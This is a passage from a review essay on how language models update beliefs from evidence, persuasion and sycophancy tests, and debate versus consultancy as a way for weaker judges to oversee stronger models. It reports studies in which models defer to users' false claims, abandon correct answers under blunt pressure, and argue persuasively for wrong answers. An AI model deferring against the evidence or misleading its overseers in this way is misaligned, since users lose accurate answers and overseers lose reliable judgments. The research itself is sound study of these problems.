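The wording of the question may explain part of the overshoot. The prompt told the model to predict the next flip by answering A or B, and the researchers used the token probability of the answer as the model's belief. If a coin lands heads three times in four, the best single guess is always heads. A model that puts nearly all its probability on that guess will look overconfident on this measure, even if it has correctly estimated the coin's bias as 75%.

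How the flips were divided between messages also affected the result. For Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, the average error was 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 with ten per message and 18 with all hundred in a single message. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they split the same words into separate records.

In a second task, models used up to fifty film ratings to estimate which of four types of viewer a user was and how that user would rate another film. The table shows how far each model's probabilities were from the Bayesian ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

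| Model | Type of viewer | Rating of the new film |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 62 | 40 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 56 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 47 | 66 |

Larger models were generally better at recognising the viewer, but their probabilities for the next rating were further from the correct ones. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because the Bayesian calculation used full rating distributions and the models were given only averages. Larger models could again have done worse because they settled on one best guess. Naming the most likely type in the prompt improved some models' predictions, so these models weren't fully using the information they had about the viewer. Models also drifted to extremes in a medical task, where they judged how urgent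 a patient's symptoms were. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models called between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases emergencies.

### How a model can move too little and too far

The results of Imran and colleagues and of Samanta and colleagues look contradictory because the two studies compare models with different standards. Imran and colleagues test whether a model moves as far as its own view of the evidence implies, while Samanta and colleagues use the coin task to test whether it moves as far as the evidence warrants.

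A model can fail both tests in opposite directions, updating too little for its own estimate of the evidence's strength and too much for the true strength. Suppose a piece of evidence is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, but the model treats it as twenty times as likely. Starting from even odds, the correct probability is 75%, and the model's estimate implies 95%. If the model's log-odds shift by half of what its estimate implies, it ends at 82%.

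Another difference is that Imran and colleagues used models without chat training, while Samanta and colleagues used models with it. Samanta and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated before chat training and much less so after it. It is therefore quite possible that larger models are both more consistent and more extreme. The correlation that Imran and colleagues measured would not show whether larger models are more extreme, because it ignores the overall size of the shifts.

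Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, also found that models broadly follow Bayes' rule on coin flips, but attribute most of the error to poor starting beliefs. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) similarly attributes errors more to wrong assumptions about the task than to faulty updating. If these explanations are right, more evidence should eventually correct the error, but in the coin task the larger models often remained too extreme as the flips accumulated.

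### Evidence whose strength the model has to judge

Real findings, unlike coin flips, vary in how much evidence they provide. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from published biology. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a gene in one cancer cell line. The model is given up to sixteen results from related experiments, such as those on a similar drug or another cell line, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true after each one. The researchers know the result of the experiment that directly tests the hypothesis.

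They then checked whether the size of the models' updates was justified by how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. A slope of 1 means the updates were the right size, and a slope below 1 means the model moved too far, which is the reverse of the gradient used by Imran and colleagues. Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3-30B, answering without reasoning first, had a slope of 0.13, so when it multiplied the odds of a hypothesis by ten, the evidence justified multiplying them by only about 1.3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less.

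Given one true and one false hypothesis, both of these stronger models would rate the true one higher about three times in four. But their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that their average squared error was no better than if they had always answered 50%. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol combined reports almost perfectly when the prompt stated how reliable each report was. Judging how much to infer about one drug from a result for another is harder than adding up weights supplied in the prompt.

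Igoe and colleagues also tested directly whether the effects of separate pieces of evidence add together. They measured the effects of a supporting result and an opposing result separately, then showed the model both. For Qwen3-30B without reasoning, the combined effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7.5 decibans, a factor of nearly six in the odds. Weak evidence can even seem to reduce the effect of strong evidence: in the simulated jury decisions of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. In the study by Weaver and colleagues, readers of "top 10" lists made a similar error, which looks like averaging.

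Training can correct much of this. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B using a score that is best, on average, when the model states its true probability. The slope rose from 0.13 to 0.89, and the remaining gap from 1 could be chance. When they trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it still gave probabilities of about the right size but was much worse at telling which hypotheses were true. Learning how far to update in general seems to carry over to new subjects more easily than learning which evidence is strong.

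The choice of training answers also affects how well a model updates. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied versions of Gemma-2-9B that recommend one of three flights to a user after inferring the user's preferences from earlier choices. The version trained on a Bayesian program's recommendations agreed with that program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the flights users really preferred. The model without either kind of training was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The program's recommendations are sometimes wrong, but they always reflect the evidence so far, which is probably why training on them teaches updating better.

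### What the earlier evidence is still worth

The more evidence a belief already rests on, the less new evidence should change it. Someone who has seen 32 heads in 64 flips and then sees 12 heads in 16 should put the probability of heads at 55%. If they give the first 64 flips the weight of only 20, their estimate rises to 61%. Li and colleagues used this effect to measure how many new observations a model's existing belief counts as. They gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a full record of 64 flips or a one-line summary of the counts, followed by 16 new flips.

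The record and the summary should each have counted as 64 flips. The models treated the record as equivalent to between 20 and 53 flips and the summary as equivalent to between 9 and 151, and the largest models were no more accurate than the smallest. Models of 8 to 12 billion parameters gave a summary of 64 flips roughly the same weight as a summary of 8, so they largely ignored the number of flips. Layout also affected the predictions, though it should not have. When 16 new flips continued on the same line as the old record, three models hardly changed their next-flip predictions, but they did change them when the same flips appeared on a new line.

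Li and colleagues conclude that these models estimate the weight of their evidence again from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count. Writing the count down fixed this for three of the models. When they reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, and 64 flips then counted as 58 to 67, whether presented as a record or a summary. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record, so even a leading model can weigh the same evidence differently depending on how it is written.

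## What moves a model in persuasion tests?

Persuasion tests press a model to accept a conclusion, whereas tests that use coin flips or laboratory results only give it evidence. The experimenters record the model's answer to a question, present a case against that answer and ask again. They then measure whether the model switched to another answer or how far its probability shifted.

The share of answers that switch is a poor score by itself because it combines switches away from wrong answers, which are improvements, with switches away from right ones. A good test therefore reports separately how often the model accepts the challenge when its first answer was wrong and when it was right.

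Even these two rates can mislead, because a careful reader will sometimes accept a false claim for good reasons. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and another option 5%. A source that is right 90% of the time names the other option. If the source's errors fall evenly on the nine wrong options, the source is 81 times as likely to name that option when that option is correct as when the model's own answer is correct. The odds between the two answers shift from 16 to 1 for the model's own to about 5 to 1 for the other, so the model should switch. If the source were right only half the time, it would be 9 times as likely instead of 81, and the model should keep its answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) therefore judges an update by the support available at the time, whether or not the new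 answer turns out to be correct.

### Long rebuttals and blunt ones

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, ran the standard test on eight models from 2024 and 2025, with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic. The rebuttals came from other models that had answered the same question differently, so they were not written to mislead. The model's first answer was right in about half of the cases, and the rebuttal was right in the rest. The table gives average acceptance rates.

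| Challenge | All cases | Model was wrong | Model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and answer | 56.1% | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| The same with half the sentences removed | 43.3% | 51.9% | 34.3% |
| Answer alone, in a formal request to reassess | 24.1% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 64.5% | 42.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 92.9% | 75.7% |
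| Both answers side by side, with the model as judge | 43.6% | 55.7% | 31.1% |

Among the formal rebuttals in the first three rows, longer ones won more often in every model. But removing half the sentences removes reasoning as well as length, and the study did not test rebuttals padded to full length with empty text. Another check suggests that quality plays a part. For 319 disagreements, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each side's reasoning out of 25. On average, models' own reasoning scored 2.6 points higher than the rebuttal when they kept their answer and 0.9 points lower when they gave way. However, the check did not control for length, and the scoring model may itself prefer longer text.

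Neither length nor reasoning can explain the fifth row. "The answer should be C" contains the same information as the formal version with the answer alone, yet it raised acceptance by 60 points. For DeepSeek-V3, the rate rose from 8% to 83%. The formal version includes a request to weigh the new answer against the model's earlier analysis. Without that request, a model could easily treat the blunt sentence as a correction from someone who knows the answer, or as an instruction. The 60-point increase may therefore reflect obedience as much as persuasion.

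Kim and Khashabi rank the challenges by subtracting the last column from the one before it. Side-by-side judging does best, at 24.6 points, against 21.1 for full rebuttals and 17.1 for the blunt sentence. This ranking depends on the even split between right and wrong first answers. With that split, full rebuttals raise accuracy by about 11 points. If the model had been right in 80% of the disagreements, the same acceptance rates would lower its accuracy by 23 points, because it would gain 0.2 × 66.4 = 13 and lose 0.8 × 45.2 = 36. Side-by-side judging would lower accuracy by 14 points and the formal answer alone by only 7. Among the formal rebuttals, a user who is usually wrong therefore does less damage by giving no reasons, but the blunt sentence also gives none and would lower accuracy the most, by 42 points.

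Giving many arguments may work for some claims and fail for others. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, gave models eleven strategies for spreading false claims, including flattery, appeals to authority and a large number of arguments. No strategy was best for every model and subject. In one example, GPT-4o tried to persuade a copy of itself that the Royal Society of British Artists had made Thai its official language. Many superficial arguments succeeded, while an appeal to authority failed. The results were reversed for the claim that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris.

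### Rival advocates in hard legal cases

Many arguments concern questions on which experts disagree, so there is no answer key as there is for multiple-choice questions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used fifteen appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, covering both sides of every case. Twenty judge set-ups, which differed in the model used or its amount of reasoning, then read the facts and one argument from each side. A short version of the paper appeared in April 2026, and a later version added most of the tests described below.

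Suttle and Lillis had no correct verdicts to compare against, so they measured how far the outcome depended on which advocate had written the arguments. Each advocate argued a randomly chosen side, so each would win half the time if the judge ignored the arguments. Their persuadability score is the distance between an advocate's win rate and one half. If one advocate wins 75% of its cases against another, the judge's score for that pair is 0.25.

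Every judge's decisions depended partly on which models acted as advocates. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of cases. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, it won 73% to 79%, depending on the settings. Some influence is desirable, since a judge should be open to argument. These figures don't show how much is too much, but a litigant with the weaker advocate would have reason to worry about a judge at 91%.

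A low score is also ambiguous, because it can come from a judge with its own view of the case or from one that can't tell the arguments apart. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but its apparent independence was mostly noise. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties, it changed its verdict in 58% of trials, close to the 50% expected by chance, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 11%. In a second test, the judge received only an argument against the verdict it had reached unaided. GPT-5-nano abandoned its verdict in 82% of these trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7% to 11%.

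The number of arguments had a small effect that differed between judges. In five set-ups (all four versions of Qwen3 and one of GPT-5-nano), the advocate who made more arguments won significantly more often, in up to 59% of cases. In three others (both settings of Gemini 3 Pro and one of GPT-5.1), the advocate who made fewer arguments won more often, in up to 57% of cases. The other twelve showed no clear preference. Because of the word limit, an advocate who made five points had less space for each than one who made three, so this comparison tests the number of arguments with total length held roughly constant.

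Two problems weaken the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.3 arguments per text and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.5, so a preference for more arguments could partly be a preference for Claude's writing. The argument counts were also unreliable. Two research assistants agreed on the number of arguments in only one of 50 texts. The study used Claude's counts, which had a correlation of 0.55 with a standard based on the assistants' counts.

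Using a variety of argument types mattered even less. Suttle and Lillis sorted arguments into four types: the wording of the law, its purpose, its place in the legal system, and precedent. Advocates who used more than one type did slightly better before fifteen judges, but the difference was significant for only three, and the largest was about 4% more wins than expected. The odds of winning were about a third lower for texts that relied mainly on a law's purpose than for those that relied on its wording. That may be due more to the cases than to the judges, because an advocate whose side has no support in the wording will tend to argue from purpose.

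### Legal content, rhetoric and expert opinion

A better advocate might win by finding better legal points or by putting the same points more attractively. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had used. If content matters, the summary should help, and it should help weak advocates most. When a model argued against itself, the copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but only 51% to 68% of the time, and only one of the eight results was significant on its own. GPT-4o, the weaker of the two advocates tested, gained more than GPT-5.1. The eight results share the same cases and advocates, so they provide less evidence than eight independent tests would.

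Judges also tended to respond more to the advocate's identity in American cases than in Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis take this as a sign that content matters, because models know more American law and should be better at recognising good arguments about it. But with five cases per jurisdiction, the difference could come from the particular cases. Content evidently has some influence, but these tests can't show how much of an advocate's advantage it explains.

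Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. Like the model judges, both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, whereas the model judges consistently did. The model judges may be responding to something that lawyers don't value, but the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their rankings are too noisy to show this.

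### Models and people reading the same arguments

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models with people on a larger scale, using arguments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, played the original poster and judged whether each reply would change their view.

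The models matched the real outcome for 54% to 59% of replies, where guessing would match 50%. GPT-5.5 did best and GPT-4o-mini worst. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the models had no information about the poster beyond the post. Some replies marked as failures may also have succeeded later in the conversation. The poster's reaction isn't a standard of good judgment either, because people can be persuaded by bad arguments. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so if several models accept the same argument, their judgments shouldn't be counted as independent.

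Length was the strongest predictor of success for both groups. Longer replies raised the odds of persuasion by a factor of 1.46 for people and 1.36 for models, on the study's scale, so length had no more effect on models than on people. As with the rebuttals, longer replies usually contain more content, and the study can't separate the effect of content from that of length.

People were more likely to accept replies that introduced words and ideas missing from the original post, while models more often accepted replies that stayed close to it. The human preference makes more sense by the additive standard, since a reply that repeats the poster's own material offers little new evidence. Models also accepted only 24% of purely emotional appeals, compared with 42% for people, but there were only about 60 such replies.

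### Who is speaking and who is listening

Models tend to be less persuaded by an argument when they read it as an outsider. In the experiment by Kim and Khashabi, acceptance of the full rebuttal fell from 56.1% in conversation to 43.6% when the model compared the two answers as a judge. Acceptance fell for seven of the eight models and rose for GPT-4o-mini. Chen and colleagues found that all eight of their models were harder to persuade when asked to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from wrongly accepting many replies to wrongly rejecting about as many, so it became stricter but not more accurate.

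Suttle and Lillis found that some models change their answer more often when the conversation includes the answer they gave earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its verdict in 11% of trials when given the facts and an opposing argument, and in 55% when the conversation also contained its own earlier verdict. The GPT models changed their verdicts less often when their earlier verdicts were included.

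Researchers often explain such results by *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with a user's views at the expense of accuracy. The usual account is that people rate agreement highly, so training on their ratings teaches models to seek approval. In October 2026, Shapira and colleagues tested whether models instead treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong option, and varied the sentence's stated source. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

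A claim from a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool influenced the models far more than the same claim from the user. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option. The models also accepted claims more often when the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%, as Bayes' rule requires. However, they gave the user's claims somewhat more weight than those of an unnamed friend or stranger, which is harder to justify.

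Another test examined whether models are swayed because a claim comes from the user or because the user will read the answer. Some prompts told the model that the user would see its answer, and others that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, and separate checks showed that the models had understood who would read the answer. This is fairly strong evidence that the models weren't simply trying to please the reader. Training for approval could still have created a habit of deferring to users that persists even when they won't see the answer.

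In the same study, when a user merely repeated a different view after Llama-3.1-8B had answered, the model gave way 85% of the time. A system prompt against sycophancy cut this to 25%. When the user instead wrote something like "the relevant principle points to" the other answer, the model gave way 90% of the time, and the same system prompt cut this only to 79%. Although the user never named the principle, the appeal to one moved this small model nearly as much as an actual reason would have.

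### Why resistance alone is a poor score

Many persuasion tests push models only towards false answers. For example, *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, January 2026) tested six older models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hateful posts. GPT-4o wrote up to four messages supporting the wrong answer, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each message, a separate question checked the model's current answer. The resistance score is 100 minus the percentage of questions on which the model went from right to wrong.

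GPT-4o-mini averaged 72, Qwen2.5-7B 49, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B 33, and Llama 3.2-3B 3.5. Asking the models to state their confidence as they answered usually made them less steady, lowering the score in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. The main results average the four kinds of appeal together, so they don't show whether repetition worked better than logic.

Huang and colleagues then tried to make the models more resistant to persuasion, either by instructing them to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments or by training each model on 400 cases in which it had given in. The scores below come from this second experiment.

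| Model | No intervention | Instruction | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

A model that never changed its answer would score 100, so GPT-4o-mini's 98.6 could reflect either good judgment or resistance to changing its answer. The researchers checked that the trained models still answered most questions correctly at the start, but not whether they would still accept a correction.

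In Shapira and colleagues' comparison of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, half of the questions were ones the model had answered incorrectly, and on those the added claim supported the correct answer.

| Model | Accepted the user's suggestion | Accepted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A model that could perfectly tell correct suggestions from wrong ones would accept 50% of them. Opus 5 accepted 27% of suggestions from credible sources, so it must have rejected at least 46% of the correct ones. Sonnet 5 accepted 98%, so it must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones. A test of sycophancy alone would rank Opus far ahead, because the correct suggestions it rejected would not affect its score. Sonnet's behaviour is easier to defend than it looks, since nothing in the prompt marked the credible sources as mistaken. Its acceptance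 rate also differed more between users and credible sources, by 20 points compared with 6 for Opus. Which model is preferable depends on how reliable its users and sources are.

Attempts to reduce sycophancy tend to make models less responsive to credible sources as well as to users. When Shapira and colleagues added system prompts that warned only about the user's opinions, models followed both users and credible sources less. Across the four recent models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. In two small open-weight models, they also set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, chosen using only examples in which the model had given in to a user. On new questions, Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to users 38% of the time instead of 57%. But when it had answered wrongly and a reliable source named the correct answer, its log-odds for that answer rose by 2.9 instead of 6.1. Its scores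 on general tasks hardly changed, and removing random weights of similar size had no such effect. At least in these small models, deferring to users and learning from good sources seem to depend on some of the same weights.

### Training for resistance and acceptance together

A better training target would reward a model for changing its answer when the evidence is good and keeping it when it isn't. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this with Llama 3.2-1B, on questions such as how a negotiation will end or whether an action is moral. They asked the model how likely an outcome was, then how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. From these replies, they used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the model should give after seeing the evidence. One method trained the model on the 600 replies closest to the calculated probabilities.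 The other used direct preference optimisation, with the closer reply as the preferred one.

The researchers then added an opinion to the evidence, from either a named third person or the user. The table shows how far each opinion moved the model's log-odds when the model gave a single estimate.

| Version of Llama 3.2-1B | Third person's opinion | Further shift if the user holds it | Total shift for the user |
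|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Trained on examples | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Trained on preferences | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

Before training, a user's opinion could move the model's estimate from 50% to 76%, while anyone else's had no clear effect. Training on examples nearly removed the extra weight the model gave the user's opinion, but mostly by making the model follow other people as well. Training on preferences reduced the total shift the most, to the equivalent of a move from 50% to 67%. When the researchers took five estimates per question, training on preferences still reduced the total shift, from 0.51 to 0.34, but training on examples raised it to 0.77.

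The standard in this study is the probability the model should give after seeing the evidence alone, so any weight the model gives to an opinion counts as an error unless it happens to offset another error. Atwell and colleagues found such offsets often. When a model had reacted too weakly to the evidence, a user's opinion in the same direction usually brought it closer to the standard. Training towards this standard can teach a model to ignore bare opinions while still using other evidence, but it can't teach a model to give an expert's opinion more weight than a stranger's. Results from a billion-parameter model are also weak evidence about what the method would do for a larger one.

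The training described earlier, which rewarded models for ignoring relayed reports and responding to new observations, comes closer to a balance. But its prompts identified which reports were new and gave the reliability of their sources. To extend it to ordinary arguments, someone would have to decide how far each argument should move a reader, and the two law graduates disagreed about which argument was more persuasive in nearly half of their pairs.

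## Do debates before a model judge reward the better argument?

In the legal cases that Suttle and Lillis used, nobody could say which verdict was correct. Other experiments use questions with known answers and count how often the judge picks the correct one. Most of them compare debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

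Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. Consultancy, the comparison condition, is closer to ordinary use than debate is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

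### Who knows what, and how the judge is scored

Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran the best-known version in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debates worked as follows.

1. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens, which the judge never sees.
2. The judge gets a question about the story and two answers, one correct and one tempting but wrong.
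3. Each debater argues for one answer over three rounds, with up to 150 words per round. Both write at the same time and see only the earlier rounds.
4. The debaters can quote the story. A program marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text, and the judge's instructions are to trust only verified quotations.
5. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Model judges do this twice, with the debaters in a different order each time.

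A consultancy also lasts three rounds, but the consultant gets 300 words per round, so both formats contain at most 900 words of argument. The consultant argues for the correct answer in half the runs and the wrong one in the other half, so a judge that always believes the consultant scores 50%.

These rules make debate a useful test of whether judges respond to the strength of arguments or to their volume. Both sides get the same number of turns and words, so a judge that favours the side with more text has little basis for choosing between them. In a consultancy, all the arguments support one answer, and a judge swayed by volume will tend to accept it whether it is right or wrong. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

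| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judges' 54% accuracy in consultancies means that they accepted a consultant's answer only 8 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Judges were much more accurate with debates, but a model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time.

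### When the judge can see everything

Hiding the story makes the judge depend on the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps a judge that has all the information but less skill. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets. For three sets, they hid an article from the judge. Five others covered subjects such as mathematics and logic with nothing hidden, and one included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

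Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies in all nine sets. This is a weak test, because half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer. A harder test is to compare debate with a judge answering the question alone. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate improved accuracy for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. When nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Khan and colleagues had found much the same when GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself. With nothing hidden, debate beat the best simple method in only one of ten sets of questions.

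Much of debate's early success may therefore come from giving the judge evidence it lacked. That is still useful, but we learn less from it about whether a judge can recognise the better of two arguments.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at the more realistic case in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have given anyway. These consultants were right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the question type, so a judge could score well by always agreeing. Judges found right and wrong consultants about equally convincing. When an opponent argued the other side, judges caught far more of the stronger model's mistakes but also rejected a few more of its correct answers.

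### Do persuasive debaters help or mislead?

If judges reward good arguments, they should become more accurate as debaters improve. Khan and colleagues varied skill mainly by having a debater draft up to 32 versions of each speech and having another model choose the most persuasive one. This method needs no answer key because it selects only for persuasiveness. In debates, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, and debaters arguing for the correct answer gained more than their opponents did. In consultancies, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because the selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for correct ones.

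Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of the same tendency in debates across more subjects. Choosing the best of four drafts made a debater win more often but did not make the judge clearly more accurate.

The advantage of truth in these debates may also come partly from the debaters' training. Chat models learn to be honest, and Khan and colleagues saw them concede when they had to defend a wrong answer. The models conceded less often when the researchers chose tempting wrong answers. A model trained to win by any means might argue for falsehoods more effectively than these models did.

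### A critic that may agree

A newer design does not require any model to defend a falsehood. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026), a strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its solution without a critic. Neither condition hid any information from the judge.

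The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. Judges received a macro-F1 score, which averages how well they identify correct solutions and how well they identify wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41%.

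The table shows how much the critic raised that score. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself, first for judging without the critic and then with it.

| Strong model and judge | Problems | Gain in points | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
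| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain in the first row to 7.3 points, so the exact gains depend on the prompt's wording.

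Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarising it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings, and neither held in the other two.

The evidence for the first condition is stronger. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, so even a judge that checked everything would have had little to gain. In the successful ones, judges that saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own score, about what they would have scored by copying its verdicts. Their high rates of checking suggest that they did more than copy. But no pairing combined a good critic with a judge that failed to check, so these results don't show whether checking matters. With only five pairings,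 the researchers treat the rule as a hypothesis.

The critic mostly erred by approving wrong solutions. This is to be expected, because the critic was a copy of the model that wrote the solutions, and the two are likely to share mistakes. A critic from another model family might do better, because its errors would be closer to independent of the solver's.

### More words, more rounds and more speakers

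Only some of these experiments vary the amount of argument while keeping the question fixed. The preference for longer speeches mentioned earlier comes from a tournament in which Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 debate 291 questions, with each model aiming for 100, 200 or 300 words per speech. The researchers considered the preference a bias and set strict word limits in their main experiments. But a debater with 300 words can also fit in more quotations, so the tournament doesn't show that empty words win debates.

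Adding text on both sides does little to change the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one and found no significant change. A weakness of their main comparison, between debate and consultancy, is that debate judges read about twice as much advocacy, because each debater and consultant had 150 words per turn. But the extra text probably doesn't explain debate's advantage, since one-round debates worked about as well as three-round debates.

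Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds. GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate as a judge, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. In one of their tests with human judges, debaters wrote either 80–110 or 300–350 words per speech. Across all the experiments with human judges and GPT-4 debaters, accuracy in non-interactive debates stayed between 86% and 92%.

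In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a single criticism from a good critic helped the judge more than additional argument from either side. When the researchers removed the rebuttals and showed the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement, the verdicts in the successful pairings matched those from full debates 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming tasks, they also replaced the critic with a second consultant, which added advocacy without an independent check. In this preliminary test, the second consultant did not close the gap to debate.

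Another experiment by Khan and colleagues suggests that adding arguments to evidence can make model judges less accurate. Debaters submitted quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Commentary around a quotation let the dishonest debater try to explain away what the story said. This result depends on a program that checks quotations, and many real disputes have nothing comparable.

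The order of the answers also affected verdicts. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when they swapped the answers and was more than 98% confident both times. Kenton and colleagues found that judges favoured the answer in one position more in debates than in other formats. Letting one debater reply to the other's latest speech made no significant difference.

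None of these tests pads one debater's speech with words that add no content while leaving the opponent's speech unchanged. The padding tests described earlier do this with ordinary answers, and running them on debate speeches would show whether having an opponent protects a judge from length bias.

### Claims on which people already have a view

The judges of a debate about an unfamiliar story have no stake in the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used 121 claims about Covid-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about Covid and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to relevant sources, and the judges could ask questions.

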